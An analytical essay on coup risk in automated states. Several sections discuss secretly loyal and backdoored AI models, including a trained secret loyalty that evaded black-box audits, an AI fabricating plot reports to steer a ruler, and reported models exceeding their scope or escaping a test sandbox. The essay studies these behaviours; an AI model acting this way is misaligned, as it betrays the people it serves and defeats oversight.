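On a third view of the automated state, whom the AI systems obey depends on the people who train them, write their instructions or supply them. If a ruler sent his engineers home for a month and everything kept working, he would know that the systems could run without the engineers, but he still wouldn't know whom the systems obeyed. Some of the people who shaped them may have finished their work before he hired his first operator. He could therefore vet his operators perfectly and still have 200 loyal people running AI systems that obey someone else.

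An AI system's instructions can decide who rules even if nobody tampers with them. Suppose the ruler's drones are instructed to obey "the head of state". A plotter who seizes the palace and finds a judge to swear him in may be able to command the drones, because the instruction refers to an office. If the instruction names the ruler, the drones won't obey the plotter, but after the ruler dies they also won't oby his son until somebody edits the instruction, and whoever does that can choose the next ruler.

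A ruler can read an AI system's instructions, or pay someone to read them. He can't read a model's training in the same way, so a plotter with something to hide would probably hide it there.

### Secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They distinguish such a system from one with a backdoor, which misbehaves in a fixed way on a few rare inputs. For example, a surveillance system with a backdoor might ignore one particular face, while a secretly loyal one might detect that the police were about to question the plotter's friend and delete the file without being told to.

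They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, because executives have wide power over their firms and can demand permissions that other staff lack. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also arrange it. A ruler who builds his own models would have most to fear from the head of his AI programme, who would probably also vet everyone else in it.

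A secret loyalty could then pass from one model to the next. AI companies already use their models to write much of the code for later ones, and a secretly loyal model could use that work to make its successor loyal to the same person. The first insertion is the hardest, because staff or other models might notice and object. After that, the loyalty could be passed on until it reaches a model used by an army whose own engineers did nothing wrong. Vetting the people who train the current model would not remove a loyalty inserted several models earlier.

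The danger is greater because the whole AI workforce might derive from a single model, in which case a plotter would need to corrupt only that model. To get 10,000 policemen on his side, he would have to approach many of them, and one might report him.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why an outsider might miss this. The auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and the company may refuse to show them its training data for security reasons. If AI does most of the development work, fewer people will be there to notice an odd change. An autocrat could force a domestic company to open its files, though he would still need someone he trusted to read them.

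In April 2025, however, they judged that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Insertion took a lot of technical work, and the deception that developers could then train into a model was easy to discover. They expected better AI to make insertion easier, though detection might improve too.

### Planting hidden objectives and looking for them

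In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective to test whether several teams could find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and the one team that could only question the model failed.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the experiment closest to a plotter's situation, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of Qwen, an openly available model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

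Then they tried to detect the loyalty by questioning their own models. Without the politician's name, none of five questioning techniques found anything, even when the questions drew on knowledge of what triggered the behaviour. With the name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17 per cent).

This is less discouraging for a ruler than for an ordinary auditor, because the ruler probably has a list of suspects. If he lists 20 suspects and 50 situations in which a machine might help one of them, he has 1,000 combinations to test. At the 20 conversations per combination that Lamerton and Roger suggest, that makes 20,000 conversations. They consider such searches too expensive once the lists get even moderately long, but a frightened government might be willing to pay.

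A bigger problem is that the ruler might blame an innocent man. When the auditors supplied both the politician's name and the triggering situation, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits before any tampering, against 40 per cent afterwards. A ruler who tests his system for loyalty to the defence minister may therefore see signs of it even when there is none. He would need to run the same test with other names, as Lamerton and Roger did, and trust the comparison over his suspicions.

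Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their doctored conversations with harmless ones and had another AI model rate a random hundred for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was doctored, five of the seven with the worst rating were doctored. When one in 32 was doctored, one of the three with the worst rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger warn that a cleverer attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent. An auditor also needs the real data, and the person who hands it over may be the one who doctored it.

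The results don't make secret loyalty look easy for the plotter either. The models were small, and the loyalty showed up less reliably in conversations unlike the training examples. In the versions with diluted training data, it appeared in at most 3 per cent of such audits. A plotter needs a system that will act on the night of the coup, and he might not stake his life on one that works 70 per cent of the time in rehearsal.

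There is also some evidence that models are bad at keeping secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes experiments in which models were given a secret word and told not to reveal it while writing a story. One model with the word "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Models told to actively hide the word tended to write about something so different that the avoidance was detectable. But these models had the secret in their instructions, and a loyalty that comes from training might not leak in the same way.

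### Harari's over-mighty subordinate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that an AI system could control a dictator even if nobody has corrupted it. In *Nexus* (2024), he recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and became almost a puppet of Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, who controlled what information reached him. Harari imagines an algorithm waking a modern dictator at four in the morning to report that the defence minister is about to kill him, and asking for permission to strike first. If the dictator believes every such warning, the algorithm controls him, but if he ignores one, the minister may really kill him.

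Harari argues that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies to an AI system that seeks power, because the system has to manipulate only one suspicious person. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or ambitious. If its builders reward it for every plot it prevents, it may learn to report plots that don't exist, leading the ruler to remove loyal ministers.

In AD 31, however, Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day. Tiberius could do this because he still had a way to send messages that Sejanus did not control and a man to replace him. Tacitus reports that Macro later had Tiberius smothered. A modern ruler could keep a second AI system to check the first, much as Saddam Hussein kept several security services.

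That works only if the systems don't cooperate. Two copies of one model might cooperate, and so might two models built with help from the same secretly loyal AI. Cooperation would probably be harder between systems from different companies.

A machine can also overstep its orders without manipulating anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A model can exceed its scope without pursuing power. An agent told to repair one server might change the settings on another because that seemed the quickest way to finish. But if the agent's task is to prevent unrest and the other server belongs to the army, a ruler may not care much whether it was pursuing power.

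A developer can hold back a model that oversteps its orders before anyone depends on it, but a ruler who discovered the same fault after dismissing his police would have to either keep using the model or go without police.

### Foreign suppliers

A government that rents its AI from abroad also depends on a supplier that can stop the service. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the cluster, which gives the ruling family a role because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser. But two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it.

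Rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local faction to join, and American engineers might appeal to a ruler for the same reason. But the engineers' employers have to obey the US government. Any Emirati ministry that came to depend on the cluster would therefore also depend on the US government, even though operating the cluster wouldn't put OpenAI in charge of the ministry.

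On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

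In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Customers abroad had no part in the dispute. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other government departments had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

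Two weeks later the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

So a foreign government that had built its police system on Fable would have lost it for nearly three weeks. It could have switched to an older Anthropic model, since the order did not cover those, and a well-run state would have planned for this. The department's legal power is also unsettled. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses whether a company that answers a prompt from abroad has "exported" anything, but a ruler facing a coup that weekend could not have waited for a court to decide.

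Using several suppliers is the obvious precaution, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for military AI, mainly to limit the damage from a secret loyalty. But the suppliers need to answer to different governments. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, so a customer hoping to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI's newest model might have been unable to get access. Davidson and colleagues add that several developers can share one weakness if they all build their systems with the same company's AI.

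A ruler could instead download a model with published weights, which no foreign government can switch off. He would then have to trust the developer about how it was trained, since developers who release weights do not always release the training data, the evidence that helped the auditors most.

### The people behind the systems

All these routes still seem to require a human insider. Someone has to doctor the training data or edit the instructions, and in June an American minister signed a letter and Anthropic's staff carried out its instructions. If so, one could argue that staffing matters as much as ever and that the ruler has merely been vetting the wrong people.

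That is largely right about secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues regard senior insiders as the most serious threat and want security measures that bind even the top executives, such as requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards and logging what the users do. A ruler could adopt both. He would have more trouble with people he can't reach, such as an engineer who left the company two models ago or a cabinet secretary in Washington who has never heard of the ruler.

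Vetting is also a poor defence against a machine that exceeds its authority on its own. In OpenAI's July hacking test, a model escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems, which presumably nobody at OpenAI intended. Background checks look for debts, grievances and divided loyalties, so they probably would not have flagged the people who set up the test.

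## Where the three views differ

How dangerous the staff of an automated state are depends on how many insiders there are, how likely each one is to betray the ruler in a given year, and how much damage one betrayal does. Call these n, p and D. If insiders make up their minds independently, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because 1 − p is the chance that one insider stays loyal, and multiplying n of those together gives the chance that they all do.

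### The 500-fold threshold

If an ordinary state has 10,000 officials in sensitive posts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the ruler in any year, he should expect about ten betrayals a year. An automated state with a staff of 20, each equally likely to betray him, has a 2 per cent chance of a betrayal in any year. Betrayals are therefore 500 times rarer with the small staff, which is worse for the ruler only if each betrayal does more than 500 times the damage.

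If power is spread evenly, an official on a staff of 10,000 holds a 10,000th of it and a member of a staff of 20 holds a 20th, which is 500 times as much. That larger share may not in itself make the small staff worse. The small staff is worse if each member can do damage beyond his own share, for instance by making one edit that reaches every machine, and better if something stops him from using even the share he has.

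Real officials are not equally dangerous either. If 20 of the 10,000 are generals who could each do 1,000 units of damage, and the other 9,980 could each do one, the average official could do about three. The small staff would be worse if an engineer could do more than about 1,500 units, which is 500 times that average but only one and a half times what a general could do.

The threshold also depends on loyalty. It rises to 5,000 if the small staff are ten times less likely to betray the ruler than the old officials were, and falls to 50 if they are ten times more likely to.

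### When one betrayal is enough

A ruler can put up with ten leaks a year for decades, but if a single betrayal would end the regime, average damage is a poor guide to his risk. If 20 insiders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying him in any given year, the chance of at least one betrayal over 20 years is about 33 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, he would have to cut the staff to two.

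It is also unclear whom to count. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Gunitsky argues that dependence on people never disappears and "just keeps moving to a different set of people", whether engineers at home or companies abroad. If any one of 20 insiders at home or 200 people at a foreign supplier could bring the ruler down, the risk that one of them does so within 20 years is 99 per cent.

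On the view that control of the AI systems matters more than staffing, the ruler also faces a risk that vetting cannot remove. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the systems fail him because of a hidden loyalty or a supplier's decision. Even with perfectly loyal staff, he would face a 33 per cent risk over 20 years. With the original staff of 20, the combined risk from staff and systems would be 55 per cent.

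### What the arithmetic assumes

People tend to turn against a ruler at the same times, such as after a lost war or a missed payday, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose everyone is loyal in 19 years out of 20, but in the one bad year each person has a 2 per cent chance of betraying the ruler. Each person's average annual risk of betrayal is still 1 in 1,000, and a staff of 20 still has a 33 per cent chance of at least one betrayal over the 20 years. But a state with 10,000 officials would now face about 200 betrayals in a single year, and a plotter could point to each one as proof that the ruler was finished. Bad years therefore probably favour the small staff, unless its members are close enough to act together.

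The value of p is not fixed either. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) discusses Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. A small staff changes both the potential loss and the potential gain. A foreign intelligence service with $20 million to spend on bribes could offer 10,000 officials $2,000 each, or 20 engineers $1 million each. With only 20 people, the ruler could also spend more per person on pay, vetting and surveillance, so p could rise or fall.

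The damage one traitor can do depends on how many accomplices he needs, because the formula also applies to plots against the ruler. If each plotter has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away beforehand, a coup that needs 200 officers leaks 87 per cent of the time, while one that needs only two engineers leaks 2 per cent of the time. This is probably the best argument against a small staff, though it holds only if two engineers can do what took 200 officers.

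The ruler would also struggle to measure any of this. Ten years without a betrayal by his 20 staff would happen 82 per cent of the time if p were 1 in 1,000 and 37 per cent of the time if p were five times higher, so he could learn little from such a period. He may also have missed a betrayal. Software that looks for traitors would not solve this problem. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the software catches 90 per cent of traitors but wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal staff each year, about 11 of every 12 people it flags will be innocent, and each dismissal will remove a twentieth of the staff's knowledge.

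### Grimes's estimate of p

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The best-known attempt to measure something like it is in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), where Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have been exposed long ago. His model uses the same formula, with n as the number of people who know a secret and p as the chance per year that each of them reveals it, on purpose or by accident.

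He estimated p by working backwards from three secrets that had come out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

- For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, he used the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000 and a life of six years. That gives a p of about 4 in a million.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. With 6,700 people and 25 years, p again comes to about 4 in a million.
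- For the FBI's unsound forensic tests, he used 500 people and six years, which gives 245 in a million.

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, and the choice of n accounts for much of the gap. Grimes says far fewer than 30,000 people would have known about PRISM, and he used the larger number to be generous to conspirators. If 1,000 people knew, p is 30 times higher. The table shows what each value would mean for a ruler whom a single betrayal could unseat.

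| Source of the figure | Yearly chance per person | Risk over 20 years with a staff of 20 | Largest staff that keeps the 20-year risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, if 30,000 people knew | 4 in a million | 0.2% | 628 |
| PRISM, if 1,000 people knew | 123 in a million | 5% | 20 |
| FBI forensic tests | 245 in a million | 9% | 10 |
| The illustration above | 1,000 in a million | 33% | 2 |

A ruler who believed the top row could employ hundreds of people without much worry, while one who believed the bottom row would be afraid to employ almost anyone.

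The philosopher Kurtis Hagen thinks no such estimate can work. His *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) builds on David Coady's point that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so nobody can know what share come out. Using only exposed cases makes p look too high, and counting everyone who worked at an agency makes it look too low. Grimes accepts that the first bias may exist but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it, which may be true but can't be shown from his data.

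Hagen also argues that leaks often fail to expose anything. The FBI case supports him, since Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters about the tests and they ignored him for years. Grimes's method counts only the disclosure that finally succeeded. This suggests that a ruler faces more attempts at betrayal than successful ones, and that the outcome depends heavily on who hears about the first attempt.

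The mathematics also had mistakes. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret can't become unknown again once it is out. One reader pointed out in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had published models for changing probabilities in 1972. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also called the research flawed. Grimes fixed the error in a *Correction* (2016) and said his conclusions stood, since they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

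Even after the correction, Grimes treats the yearly chance of at least one leak, which cannot exceed 1, as the average number of leaks per year. In his model, a secret shared by everyone on Earth would therefore have a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year. This is why his largest imaginary hoaxes all take between three and four years to fail. The flaw barely matters for a staff of 20, because fixing it would change the chance of a leak over 20 years by less than half a percentage point.

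The bigger problem is that the number comes from men who revealed what they saw as wrongdoing to the American public: Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study. None of them was trying to take over the agency he exposed. An engineer in a dictatorship would face harsher punishment and might have different motives. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), also assumes that leaks are memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next year does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. That is hard to believe of someone whose grievances have been building for a decade.

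Grimes warns that getting rid of conspirators quickly would probably cause panic among the rest and raise p, a caveat that deserves more attention than his estimates. A ruler who kept replacing his staff with machines might have the same effect on those who remain.

### Six questions for the evidence

Nobody can look up p or D, so the useful evidence is about what raises or lowers them. Almost all of it concerns people guarding palaces, weapons and secrets, so it is much better for testing claims about staff than claims about AI systems.

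1. Can a ruler select for loyalty? If relatives and members of his own group betray him half as often as other recruits, the 20-year risk with a staff of 20 falls from 33 to 18 per cent, which helps the case that a small staff is easier to control. If relatives are just as dangerous, perhaps because they have a claim to his office, the case that a small staff is more dangerous gains. The view that control of the systems matters more survives both answers.

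2. What does loyalty cost in skill? If loyal recruits can do the work, the ruler can have a small staff he trusts. If they can't, he has to depend on able strangers, as Gunitsky and Schneier fear. He could keep the incompetent relatives instead, but then nobody in the palace could tell whether a model was secretly loyal to someone else, and control of the systems would matter more.

3. Does vetting lower p? Betrayal is so rare that this is hard to test. Showing that vetting cut p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take roughly 47,000 person-years of records for vetted people and as many for unvetted ones, so a staff of 20 would need more than 2,000 years. Large organisations such as nuclear forces offer better evidence. A clear benefit would favour a small staff, which a ruler can afford to vet thoroughly. If vetting misses grievances that develop later, each remaining insider looks more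 dangerous. If the worst betrayals come from people the ruler had no power to vet, that favours the view that control of the systems matters more.

4. Do locks and divided duties lower D? If they do, a ruler can have a safe small staff without knowing how loyal anyone is. If staff get round the locks, or two of them collude, the small staff looks dangerous again. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A ruler would presumably want that rule for everyone but himself, and whoever installed the locks would then matter more than the people they restrained.

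5. Do watchers deter? The case for a small staff suffers if the watchers themselves defect, or if people under constant suspicion become more likely to betray the ruler. AI could replace human watchers, but that only helps if it works for the ruler, which supports the view that control of the systems matters more.

6. How much can one insider do? This bears most directly on the 500-fold threshold. If states have usually absorbed the damage done by their worst defectors, a small staff looks tolerable. If one person could carry off what thousands had built, it looks much more dangerous. And if he could do so only with the help of foreign suppliers, a ruler who watched only his own staff would be watching too few people.

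## Ethnic stacking and rival armed forces

Ethnic stacking means giving sensitive posts to members of the ruler's own ethnic group, in the hope that a shared origin makes betrayal less likely. Most of the research on it concerns sub-Saharan Africa, where many rulers have done it. It seems to lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of a civil war, and the most dangerous time is probably while the ruler is still doing the stacking.

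### The allies a ruler throws out

In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asked why African rulers shut whole ethnic groups out of government when doing so invites rebellion. He combined Ethnic Power Relations, a data set on which ethnic groups share central power in each country, with his own data on the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions.

His explanation starts with factions that took power together and each control some of the soldiers. No faction can be sure that its partners won't use their soldiers to seize sole power, so each takes precautions, which look to the others like preparations for a coup. Eventually the ruler strikes first and expels his partners, often along with the rest of their ethnic group. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years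 after such a purge, the former allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

A ruler may still choose to purge a group if doing so makes it sixteen times as likely to rebel, provided the original risk was small. If a group in government had a 0.5 per cent chance of rebelling over three years (an invented figure), a purge would raise that to 8 per cent. A ruler who thought the same people had a 15 per cent chance of unseating him from inside the palace would be better off purging them, especially as a rebellion starts further away and gives him time to fight back.

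The figure also probably overstates the effect of a purge, because rulers presumably purge the allies they have most reason to fear, and some of those allies would have rebelled anyway.

A note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) on Roessler's later book describes the ruler's dilemma as a trap. If he brings more groups into the government, he reduces the risk of civil war, but his original partners get a smaller share of the benefits and may stage a coup. He can escape only if excluding groups is too dangerous to try. According to a review of the book, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, power-sharing and coups are likely to be more common, and rebellions less common, where the government and its challengers are both strong. Roessler's main examples are Benin and Ghana, two fairly small countries where several groups had a good chance of reaching the capital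 by force. Both had a series of coups after independence, but neither permanently excluded any group from power on a large scale.

Automation would probably upset this balance. If machines did the fighting, an excluded group would have much less chance of marching on the capital, and the ruler would have less reason to share power with it. He could then have the protection of ethnic stacking without its main drawback. But the inner circle would be as dangerous as before, because the factions Roessler describes fear each other for the weapons they control from inside the government.

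### Building an ethnic army

Harkness (2016), in *The Ethnic Army and the State*, examines how rulers come to have ethnic armies. Harkness argues that ethnicity matters a great deal to coups at two moments, decolonisation and democratisation, although early cross-national studies had found little consistent evidence of an effect and later work on coup-proofing had largely ignored ethnicity. At both moments, a new leader may inherit an army that someone else recruited. If he starts promoting only his own people, or starts to break up his predecessor's ethnic army, he threatens the careers of officers who are still armed and may have only a few months to act.

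The danger of a coup comes from changing the army's ethnic make-up, and once the change is complete, the same army may protect the ruler well. A study that only compared coup rates in countries with and without ethnically stacked armies might therefore find no difference. In *Military loyalty and the failure of democratization in Africa*, Harkness argues that ethnic armies tie their soldiers' fate to the regime's, which helps presidents defy term limits.

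*The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance* (2011) makes a compatible argument, using Zambia and Uganda as cases. More than a third of sub-Saharan African countries had avoided military coups altogether, and the article argues that a country is most likely to do so when its government and army have the same ethnic bias or are both balanced. Uganda had a mismatch in 1985. President Milton Obote was a Langi who favoured Langi for senior posts, but his army relied heavily on the neighbouring Acholi. Acholi officers resented this preference and overthrew him in July. The two groups had been allies, which fits Roessler's account.

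A ruler who replaced his officers with machines would change the make-up of his army more than any president in these studies did. By inference, his officers would seem to have the same motive for a coup as those Harkness studied, and they would know that the machines were not yet ready. The early stages of automation could therefore be the most dangerous for him, whatever turns out to be true of the small staff left at the end.

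### Syria, 1970 to 2024

For half a century Syria was the standard example of successful coup-proofing. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) uses the country to show why counting coups is a poor way to measure coup risk. Neither Syria nor France had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet specialists agreed that the risk was much higher in Syria. Syria, unlike France, had the underlying conditions that make coups possible, but the Asad family kept officers in check with patronage, rival forces and ethnic stacking. Belkin and Schofer expected conspiracies to return if a regime like that ever stopped using these methods.

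The most serious internal threat to Hafez al-Asad came from his brother Rifaat, who commanded the Defence Companies, the regime's main parallel force. In 1984, after illness had weakened Hafez, Rifaat moved his troops into position in Damascus. Hafez made him back down and later sent him abroad. Rifaat shared Hafez's family and sect, which the regime used to judge loyalty, but being Hafez's brother also made him a plausible successor.

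The arrangement did better in 2011, when a largely Sunni uprising began against Hafez's son Bashar. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, most of them Sunnis, but the units commanded by Bashar's relatives and trusted Alawite officers mostly held together. The regime used these units repeatedly because it did not trust Sunni conscripts to fire on Sunni crowds.

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. Aleppo fell within days as soldiers abandoned their posts. On 4 December Asad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but they kept leaving. On 8 December the rebels took Damascus, and Asad fled to Russia.

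Roessler's argument that rulers trade the risk of a coup for the risk of rebellion fits this history fairly well. No coup succeeded against the Asads after 1970, and they lost power to rebels who came largely from the Sunni majority, which they had kept out of the most sensitive posts. The exclusion was never complete, since Mustafa Tlass, a Sunni, was defence minister for three decades. The big uprising also came about forty years after the family took power, so Syria is not a test of the sixteenfold rise in rebellion within three years of a purge.

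*Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) found similar results in authoritarian regimes around the world from 1971 to 2011. Among regimes at high risk of a coup, the heavily coup-proofed ones were considerably more likely to have a civil war. Where the risk of a coup was low, coup-proofing made no difference. Powell's explanation is that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his best units away from the palace to put down a rising. Syria fits his result better than his explanation, because Asad did send his best units out but had few others he could trust.

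The collapse also weakens the idea that tying soldiers' fate to the regime will make them fight for it. Alawite soldiers had good reason to fear a rebel victory, but once they expected one, that fear became a reason to take off their uniforms and go home. A pay rise is worth little if the ruler may soon fall. Asad's foreign protectors were no help either, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had just finished a war with Israel.

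Quinlivan thought that a ruler could survive a passive army, but Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 because Syria's army put up little resistance as rebels advanced on Damascus. Automated forces look attractive by comparison because drones do not desert when defeat seems likely, although the people who refuel them might.

### Do rival forces work?

The data on counterbalancing are better, but rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to create rival forces. A simple comparison of countries with and without such forces therefore mostly compares frightened rulers with secure ones.

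Belkin and Schofer scored the coup risk of 167 states between 1960 and 2000, based on the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime, and whether the state had had a successful coup in the past ten years. The quarter of cases with the lowest scores had one coup or attempt for every 195 years that a country spent in that quarter, compared with one every seven years in the quarter with the highest scores. Part of that gap is built in, because past coups count towards the score.

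They then measured counterbalancing in 124 countries between 1966 and 1986, using the number of separate forces and the relative size of the paramilitary ones. Each extra point of coup risk was associated with about 0.3 more points of counterbalancing, after controlling for wealth, regional wars, army size and other factors. That amounts to a difference of about 2.5 points between the regimes at lowest and highest risk, or one and a half times the typical spread between cases. Rulers evidently believe counterbalancing works, but this association doesn't show that it does.

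Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College in New York State, studied whether counterbalancing, or setting up rival armed forces, helps rulers stay in power. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether the rival forces kept them there. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and she included rulers who fell.

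De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have rival armed forces. But according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*, countries with such forces had no fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

### Why a rival force resists

One of the two main explanations for why coups fail against divided forces is that the plotters cannot coordinate. Commanders of a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, while the head of the army and the head of the presidential guard rarely do. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, an earlier article by Powell, started from the expectation that rival forces would work this way.

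The other explanation is that members of the second force have their own reasons to fight. They can expect a new regime run by army officers to disband them, or at least cut their pay and privileges, and the plotters cannot credibly promise otherwise. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin compared sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that this explanation fitted the cases much better. She also found only weak links between an army's strength and the success of coups, so army size is unlikely to explain her findings.

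One of her cases is Kenya under Daniel arap Moi. In August 1982 air force men tried what Singh calls "making a fact" by seizing the radio station in Nairobi and announcing that they had taken power. But army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, did not go along, and loyal forces took the station back within hours.

A second force can help a leader even after the first has turned on him. In Panama in 1989, the officer whose company protected Manuel Noriega's headquarters led a plot against him and held him there for several hours, but loyal units from elsewhere came to free him. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made capture less likely.

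### The year after a new force

Plotters have reason to move early because officers resent a new force that competes with them for money and status, and because that force will be weakest just after the ruler creates it.

Whether a rival force is worth creating depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. About half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and so a 2 per cent chance of losing office to one. In the year he creates the force, the chance of an attempt doubles, and half of attempts still succeed because the force is not yet ready to fight, so his risk rises to 4 per cent. After that, the chance of an attempt returns to 4 per cent but only 30 per cent succeed, which lowers his risk to 1.2 per cent a year. He needs two and a half years at this lower risk to offset the added risk of the first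 year. Creating the force therefore makes sense for a ruler who expects to be in power for decades, but not for one who may not last the year.

The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. De Bruin found that new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. Her closer comparison of four countries only partly fits these results. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali relied on a popular militia, and officers overthrew him in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana had created a presidential guard, which the statistics suggest was one of the safer choices, and soldiers overthrew him in 1966.

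De Bruin concedes that the risk of a coup may lead rulers to create new forces, rather than new forces provoking coup attempts. A ruler who senses that his officers are restless may create a new force and face a coup attempt the same year, without the one causing the other. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online November 2025) makes this look more plausible. It compares the change in counterbalancing in autocracies after a failed coup with the change over the same period in autocracies that had not had one. Dictators counterbalanced more after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate.

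This may also explain why rulers meet little resistance. Just after a failed coup, the officers most likely to object are in prison or dead, and the rest have good reason to look loyal. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, purged the military after the 2016 coup attempt, when resisting him would have looked like siding with the plotters.

Rival forces that are willing to resist a coup can save the ruler, but they can also turn the attempt into a civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to do so if the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

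### Foreign guards

A ruler can hire guards from abroad instead of setting local forces against each other. Around 988, when two of his generals were in revolt, the Byzantine emperor Basil II obtained several thousand warriors from Vladimir, the ruler of Kiev. The Varangian Guard grew out of this force and protected emperors for more than two centuries. Its Scandinavian members had no relatives among the great families of Constantinople and no prospect of becoming emperor.

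Anna Komnene's history of her father's reign shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on foreign guards. In 1081 her father, Alexios Komnenos, was a rebel general outside the walls of Constantinople, looking for somebody to let him in. An ally advised him not to approach the Varangians, who regarded loyalty to the emperor as an inheritance from their fathers. He turned instead to some German mercenaries, whose commander let the rebels into the tower the Germans were guarding, and Alexios became emperor. Both groups were foreign, so foreignness alone does not explain why only one of them could be bought. The Varangians had a tradition of loyalty, which takes generations to build.

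Foreigners who stay long enough can also become a local faction. The Abbasid caliphs in Iraq relied on Turkish slave soldiers. In 861 some of those soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and their commanders spent much of the next decade choosing and removing his successors.

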